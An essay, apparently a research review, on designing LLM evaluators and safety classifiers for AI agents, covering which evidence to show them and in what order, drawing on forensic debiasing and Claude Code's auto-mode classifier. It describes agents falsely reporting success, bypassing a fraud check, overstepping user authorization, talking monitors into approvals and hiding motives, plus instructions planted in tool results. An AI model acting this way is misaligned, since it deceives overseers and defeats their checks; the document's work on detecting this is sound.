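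In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared every file, found the remaining copies, and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but still passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". In another task, the agent had to fix a bug in a computer-vision program and changed the wrong line. The judge analyzed that change and never examined the line with the bug.

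In both cases the judge checked a good deal, but the agent's work seems to have influenced what it looked for or what it accepted. *AJ-Bench* didn't test a judge that could see the environment but not the trajectory, so we can't tell from it whether blinding would have prevented these mistakes. Its results do show that the number of tool calls is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

### Deciding what to check before reading the run

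An evaluator is harder to steer if it decides what success requires before it learns what the agent did. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, describe a state-checking verifier that works this way. It receives the task and the first and last screenshots, but none of the agent's account. It lists the conditions that should hold if the task is complete, then uses tools to check them one at a time. (Some of its tools can click through menus, so it isn't strictly read-only.)

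With GPT-5.5, the method wrongly passed 8 of 169 failed desktop tasks and wrongly rejected 34 of 152 successful ones, an accuracy of 86.9%. The same model was right 78.5% of the time when it saw only the two screenshots. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had updated the file from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. The model judged the run a failure from the screenshot but passed it after reading the file.

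The evaluator's performance depended on the order of its work as well as on its access. When the researchers let Qwen3.6, a smaller model, explore the screen freely without first listing conditions, its recall fell sharply. When it couldn't find evidence of success, it apparently concluded that the agent had failed. The full method restored its recall. The remaining errors mostly came from poorly chosen conditions, such as those based on too literal a reading of the task.

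Rosset and colleagues also have their evaluator write its criteria from the task alone, before it reads the agent's actions and final answer. In an early version, the model wrote and scored the criteria in a single call, and it wrote lenient ones that the agent's run would satisfy. The current version scores the criteria first from the text of the run and then again with the screenshots, which can expose false claims that seemed plausible from the text alone. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

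This evaluator gives a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate outcome verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page earns full marks for process and fails on outcome. Separating the two lets the evaluator credit good work without counting it as success.

People seem to need this separation too. Rosset and colleagues had human annotators judge 106 runs, then showed them the evaluator's verdicts and reasons. The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of them went from success to failure. One annotator admitted giving too much credit when an agent's method looked mostly right. For example, an agent searching for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions set all the right filters but overlooked a cheaper car in the results.

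The researchers treat most of these changes as corrections, and the Porsche case clearly was one. But the annotators had just read a confident explanation from a language model. Such explanations can persuade a judge that a failed attempt succeeded, so they can presumably also mislead a person into marking a successful attempt as a failure.

The table lists the error rates of the evaluators that inspect an environment or a full set of screenshots. They judged different runs with different models, so the table isn't a ranking. The *AJ-Bench* figures are for DeepSeek-V3.2.

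| Evaluator | Reads the agent's account? | Inspects live state? | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AJ-Bench*, files and databases | Yes | Yes | 49% to 57% | 6% to 9% |
| *AJ-Bench*, office programs | Yes | Yes | 11% to 28% | 17% to 21% |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | 5% | 22% |
| Rosset and colleagues, outcome verdict | Yes | No | 1% to 8% | 31% to 32% |
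| *VeriCUA* | Yes, with limits | Yes | 5% to 14% | 12% to 40% |

The three evaluators with the fewest false passes all work through explicit requirements and control what can count as proof that each is met. Two of the three also read at least some of what the agent wrote, so access to the account doesn't distinguish the good evaluators from the bad ones.

### Limiting what a claim can prove

*VeriCUA* makes that control a rule that the judge can't ignore. Its software labels every piece of evidence "attested" or "asserted". Files that the evaluator has opened and screenshots taken after an action are attested, while the agent's reasoning and final message are asserted. An assertion can suggest where to look but can't by itself prove that the agent met a requirement. In the invented refund case, the evaluator would respond to "refund issued" by checking the database, and the run could pass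 only if the evaluator found the refund there.

The software also rejects any finding that doesn't cite a check the evaluator made. A run passes when attested evidence supports every mandatory requirement. It fails when separate checks contradict one of them. In all other cases, the evaluator gives no verdict.

*VeriCUA* wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs on phones, 13.9% on desktops and 5.4% in scientific software. These rates were between a fifth and a half of those for a judge that used the same model but answered in one call. It also rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completion. These results are partly due to its abstaining on 18% to 30% of runs, which the researchers counted as verdicts of failure. Compared with the single-call judge, its recall was 18 points higher on phones, four points lower on desktops and the same in scientific software. The two evaluators differ in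 many ways besides the rule about claims, so these figures don't isolate that rule's effect.

If the instructions say that a claim can't satisfy a requirement, reading the claim gives the evaluator no reason to stop checking. That makes it hard to argue that an evaluator must be blind to the account in order to keep checking. *AJ-Bench* used a weaker version of this rule for office programs. Its instructions ranked the live state above the trajectory and required at least two further checks. For files and databases, the instructions only asked the judge to be thorough, and the judges passed far more failures. The tasks also differed, so the instructions may not be the reason.

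Setia and colleagues' experiment could settle the question with two changes. The joint judge would need the same tools as the state-only judge on OS-Harm, with the trajectory supplied separately, and the same instruction to judge from what happened. If it still inspected fewer of the relevant files and screens, and missed more as a result, the account would be the cause. The evidence so far suggests that the tools and instructions caused most of the drop, and that a joint evaluator with strict rules of proof recognizes success at least as well as a blinded one.

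## What should each evaluator be given, and in what order?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an evaluator that never reads the agent's prose. By default, the agent used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests, many of them presumably by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, a language model classifier that approves or blocks risky actions before they happen. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software first removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and the results of those calls.

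Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Tool results are also removed because attackers can hide instructions in them, such as a line telling the agent to post private settings to a website. But removing the results can also remove evidence the classifier needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

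Anthropic also tested two other sets of inputs. When the classifier received the prose and the tool results as well, it became worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gave no figures for either comparison. It also describes adding the prose and the tool results together, so we can't tell which of them made the classifier worse.

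The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from Anthropic's own staff. A slower second stage rechecks the actions the first one flags. Adding it cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions. Because 17% of 52 is only about nine misses, the true rate for real overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

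In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but read too much into something the user wrote. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Hiding the agent's prose doesn't prevent such mistakes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and what unsaved work a command would destroy. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The update doesn't mention restoring the agent's prose, and an evaluator can use the new facts without relying on the agent's description of them.

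All of this evidence is about permission, not grading. In the invented refund case, the customer didn't get the money even though every action the agent took was permissible. The customer wanted a refund, the agent was allowed to run the refund function, and Claude Code lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so there would have been no reason for the classifier to block anything.

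### Evidence first, context later

An evaluator of success often needs some of the information withheld from the classifier. When information is useful but likely to sway the person reading it, forensic scientists have a procedure for revealing it late. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed this for DNA analysis in *Sequential Unmasking*. A crime-scene sample may be ambiguous because it is degraded or contains DNA from several people, and an analyst who already has the suspect's profile may interpret the sample to fit it.

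Under their proposal, the analyst first interprets the sample alone and writes down which genetic markers would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and sees the suspect's profile last. A separate case manager withholds information the analyst never needs, such as whether the suspect has confessed.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (*Context Management Toolbox*, 2015) thought the original version let analysts revise their first reading too freely. Analysts had to document any change, which made a biased change visible but didn't prevent it. They suggested that analysts also record their confidence in the first reading before seeing the suspect's profile. A change to a confident reading could then trigger a blind review by a second examiner.

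The biologist Jeffrey Wells objected to the 2008 proposal, arguing that nobody knew how common the bias was, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure couldn't tell whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume there was no problem. Later experiments on related tasks give some support to Wells's caution.

In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), Dror, Wolf and colleagues showed autopsy photographs from four gunshot deaths to 252 people involved in death investigations, along with background information that pointed to either suicide or homicide. Participants changed 45.4% of their first verdicts when the background came second, compared with 16.3% when the photographs came second. Their final verdicts mostly matched the background, whichever came first.

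The published counts suggest that seeing the photographs first didn't protect people from the background's influence. Among people given the suicide background, 94 of the 99 final verdicts of suicide or homicide were suicide when the photographs came first, compared with 59 of 79 when the background came first. Many participants skipped questions, so the difference may not be reliable. The background was also legitimate to consider, since a wound often can't show who fired the gun. Collecting verdicts in stages did record the background's influence, which a single verdict would have hidden.

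In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their experiment, in which 308 lay participants estimated a fictitious offender's risk of reoffending. Irrelevant details biased the estimates, and did so just as much when participants saw them only after completing a standard scoring tool. Critics fairly replied that the sequencing procedure calls for withholding irrelevant details altogether, but merely delaying them did not reduce the bias.

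A first verdict can also do harm if the evaluator sticks to it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which students playing jurors tended to repeat their tentative verdicts as their final ones. With LLM judges, a developer can reduce this risk by having a fresh copy of the model make the final decision. The fresh copy receives the evidence the first copy found, but not its verdict.

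### The same order for an agent's work

Since order alone seems to protect so little, a staged evaluation of an agent also needs a rule about what can justify a change of verdict. It could run as follows:

1. The evaluator reads the task and lists what must be true if the work succeeded.
2. It inspects the result, then records a verdict, its confidence and the evidence for each requirement. It may answer "can't tell".
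3. Software releases the agent's actions and the tool results. The evaluator looks for forbidden methods, side effects and places it should have inspected.
4. Software releases the agent's account as a list of separate claims, and the evaluator checks each one that matters.
5. The evaluator gives a final verdict. If this differs from the first, it names the evidence that justifies the change, and the agent's word alone doesn't count.

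In the invented refund case, the evaluator would look for a refund in the database, find none and record a confident fail. It would then read the log, where the crash, the edit and the "ok" explain why the refund is missing. After reading the agent's claim, "refund issued", it would check the database again, still find no refund and keep its verdict.

Suppose that the agent had correctly refunded the customer's store balance, but the evaluator had searched only the card payments. Its first verdict would again be a fail, this time with low confidence. The agent's account would mention the store balance, and the evaluator could then check the balance, find the credit and change its verdict to a pass. The account would have helped the evaluator correct a mistake without serving as proof. If the agent had instead written the refund directly into the database to get around a fraud check, the evaluator's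 first verdict would be a pass, and it would change that to a fail after seeing the agent's actions.

Software should control when each part becomes available, because asking an evaluator to ignore something it has read is unreliable. This is also true of people. According to the review *Decision-making at the crime scene*, background information influenced students' judgments even after training on bias, and in another study even after an explicit warning.

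An evaluator that reads the tool results is exposed to any instructions an attacker has planted there. Sheshanarayana and Goli told their evaluators to treat such instructions only as facts about what the agent had observed. Removing the results, as Claude Code does, is safer, but the evaluator often needs them as evidence.

The individual steps have some experimental support, but the full sequence is a proposal. It also takes several model calls, while an ordinary judge needs one. If the result is enough to judge the work and the task has no rules about method, the evaluator can reasonably stop after the second step.

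### Diets for five kinds of work

Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives a useful rule, which is to withhold evidence that is irrelevant to the task and delay evidence that is relevant but biasing. Applied to agents, this rule means evaluators should get different evidence for different kinds of work.

| Work | Show first | Delay | Withhold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results a program can check | Task, and the state before and after | Actions and tool results | The agent's account | Rejects valid work that the check didn't anticipate |
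| Code changes | Request, repository, diff without comments, independent tests | Comments, description, actions, the agent's own tests | Reasoning, and verdicts such as "tested and working" | Deliberate choices may look like bugs at first |
| Research reports | Question, report, cited passages | Log of searches and pages opened | Reasoning and narration | Finding the passages, and missing what the report left out |
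| Mathematical proofs | Problem, definitions, complete proof | Informal summary | Scratch work and expressions of confidence | The evaluator must read an argument that may be persuasive and wrong |
| Audits for misconduct | Instructions, actions, tool results, environment state | Reasoning, then the final report | Earlier grades and verdicts | Long logs and planted instructions |

**Results a program can check.** In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes the checking program from the task and the starting environment before any agent attempts the task, so no attempt can influence the standard. The program may still receive the agent's messages, as it does for customer-service tasks, so a developer who wants to grade only the outcome has to withhold those messages.

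How much else the check needs depends on the question. In simulated online shopping, *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) found that the final cart was enough to check the outcome. The verifier also needed the transcript and the store's catalog to check what the agent had told the customer about products. The larger danger is a check that is too narrow, as many were in Yin and colleagues' tests. A developer should therefore first try each check on work known to be good.

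**Code changes.** The reason to remove comments at first is that they shifted judges' verdicts in both directions in Moon and colleagues' experiment. The evaluator should see them later, because future programmers will read them and a false comment is itself a defect. Variable names should stay throughout, because judges rely on them. Hiding the agent's reasoning may reduce accuracy slightly, as it did in *R2E-Gym*, but Raghavendra and colleagues' blinded checklist did well without that reasoning.

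Blinding a test writer to the code doesn't help it catch requirements that are missing from the specification. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes a company's system in which one agent writes code from a detailed specification and another writes tests from the same specification without seeing the code. A payment feature passed, even though it ignored deposits that customers had paid outside the online payment system and misapplied discounts. The specification had left out the rules for both, so the tests didn't check them. An evaluator should therefore receive the customer's original request as well as any specification that a model has derived from it.

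A research report's claims are the product being evaluated, so the evaluator has to read them, and it needs the sources to check them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared three judges with and without the source text. On one collection of labeled claims, the judges' accuracy (averaged over sound and faulty claims) was at most 58.7% without the source and at least 77.5% with it. The cheapest judge was therefore more accurate with the source than the most expensive judge was without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much.

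For example, a user in their data asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that read only the answer found no error in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range.

The judge doesn't need all the source material. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still caught 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Extra material can even reduce precision. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, and most of their numerical predictions failed, so these figures may not carry over to other judges.

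An evaluator can't tell from the cited passages whether the agent left a source unopened. The evaluator needs the log to check that, and to test any claim that the agent read everything.

**Mathematical proofs.** The evaluator has to read every step, because the reasoning is the work being judged and a wrong proof can end in a true statement. It doesn't need abandoned attempts or remarks such as "I have checked this carefully", because a proof that is convincing only with them is incomplete.

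There is little experimental evidence for giving evaluators this material, since the judges in Tu and colleagues' test on competition problems only had to say whether the final answer was right. A grader of proofs should have time to check each step and name the first one that fails. If the agent has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check the steps. The evaluator still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, because the agent may have proved something slightly easier. Preferably, the evaluator should do this before reading the agent's explanation.

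An auditor looking for misconduct should read the agent's actions first, so that the agent's explanation doesn't influence how the auditor interprets them, and then read everything else. Anthropic treats its action check and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary, since a model can hide its motives behind innocent-looking reasoning or its intentions behind harmless-looking actions.

The auditor should form a verdict before seeing earlier ones. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people judged two faces to be more alike when told that software had found a close match, although the researchers had assigned the match scores at random. A developer who uses an audit's findings in training should avoid penalizing the agent's reasoning, which Google did by accident.

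### Testing an evaluator with and without the account

These sets of inputs are starting points, because the same reasoning made some judges more lenient and others stricter. A developer can test how the account affects a particular evaluator by borrowing the paired design from the clinical trials and having the evaluator judge the same labeled runs with and without the account, changing nothing else.

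The labels can't come from the account, and they should also be independent of the evaluator being tested. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, distinguishes a doctor's blinded "measurement" from an "endorsement" made with the machine's verdict on the screen. Only measurements make good labels for this test.

Researchers have used the paired design to check for other influences. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an audit that found LLM judges had received the average human score as a target for each clip. The researchers compared the scores the judges gave with and without that figure on the same 324 items in each arm of the study.

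Suppose that a developer runs the test on 200 failed runs, with these invented results:

| | Passes with the account | Fails with the account |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the account | 26 | 4 |
| Fails without the account | 12 | 158 |

The account changed 12 verdicts from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail, which raised the false positive rate from 15% (30 of 200) to 19% (38 of 200).

To judge whether chance could explain this, the developer needs only the 16 verdicts that changed. If the account favored neither direction, each change would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

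*p* = 2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] ÷ 2¹⁶ = 5,034 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.08,

where C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 of the 16.

This result is suggestive but falls short of the usual 0.05 standard. It doesn't show that the account is harmless, because with 16 changes the data are compatible with anything from a negligible fall in the false positive rate to a rise of about seven points. If the same pattern appeared in twice as many runs, with 24 changes one way and 8 the other, *p* would be about 0.007.

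Some of the 16 changes may be noise, because an LLM judge can give different verdicts on identical material. Noise should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it tends to obscure a real effect rather than create a false one. Repeated attempts at the same task are a worse problem, because if the 200 runs came from only 20 tasks, the verdicts would not be independent and the true *p* could be much higher.

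The test also can't show which part of the account mattered. To find out, the developer needs further versions that each hide only one part, such as the reasoning or the final report. The result applies only to this agent's way of writing, so the developer needs to repeat the test for each new model.

Sometimes the answer is obvious without any calculation. Anthropic used a paired comparison to test auto mode against 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one dangerous command among ordinary requests. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. (The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.)

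Testing only failed runs would miss any help the account gives the evaluator in recognizing good work. Suppose the developer also tests 200 successful runs, and recall without the account is 80%. If the account raises recall to 84%, *d′* stays at about 1.9, so the evaluator has become more lenient without getting better at telling successes from failures. A larger rise in recall would mean better discrimination, and a smaller one would mean worse.

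Showing the evaluator the agent's account may be the right choice for some agents even if it only makes the evaluator more lenient. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, then at these rates an evaluator that sees the account passes, on average, 2.4 more good runs and 1.6 more bad ones. Showing the account is worthwhile unless a wrong pass is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If the agent succeeds in only 10 runs, the evaluator passes 0.4 more good runs and 3.6 more bad ones, so the developer should hide the account unless a wrong rejection is at least nine times as harmful as a wrong pass.
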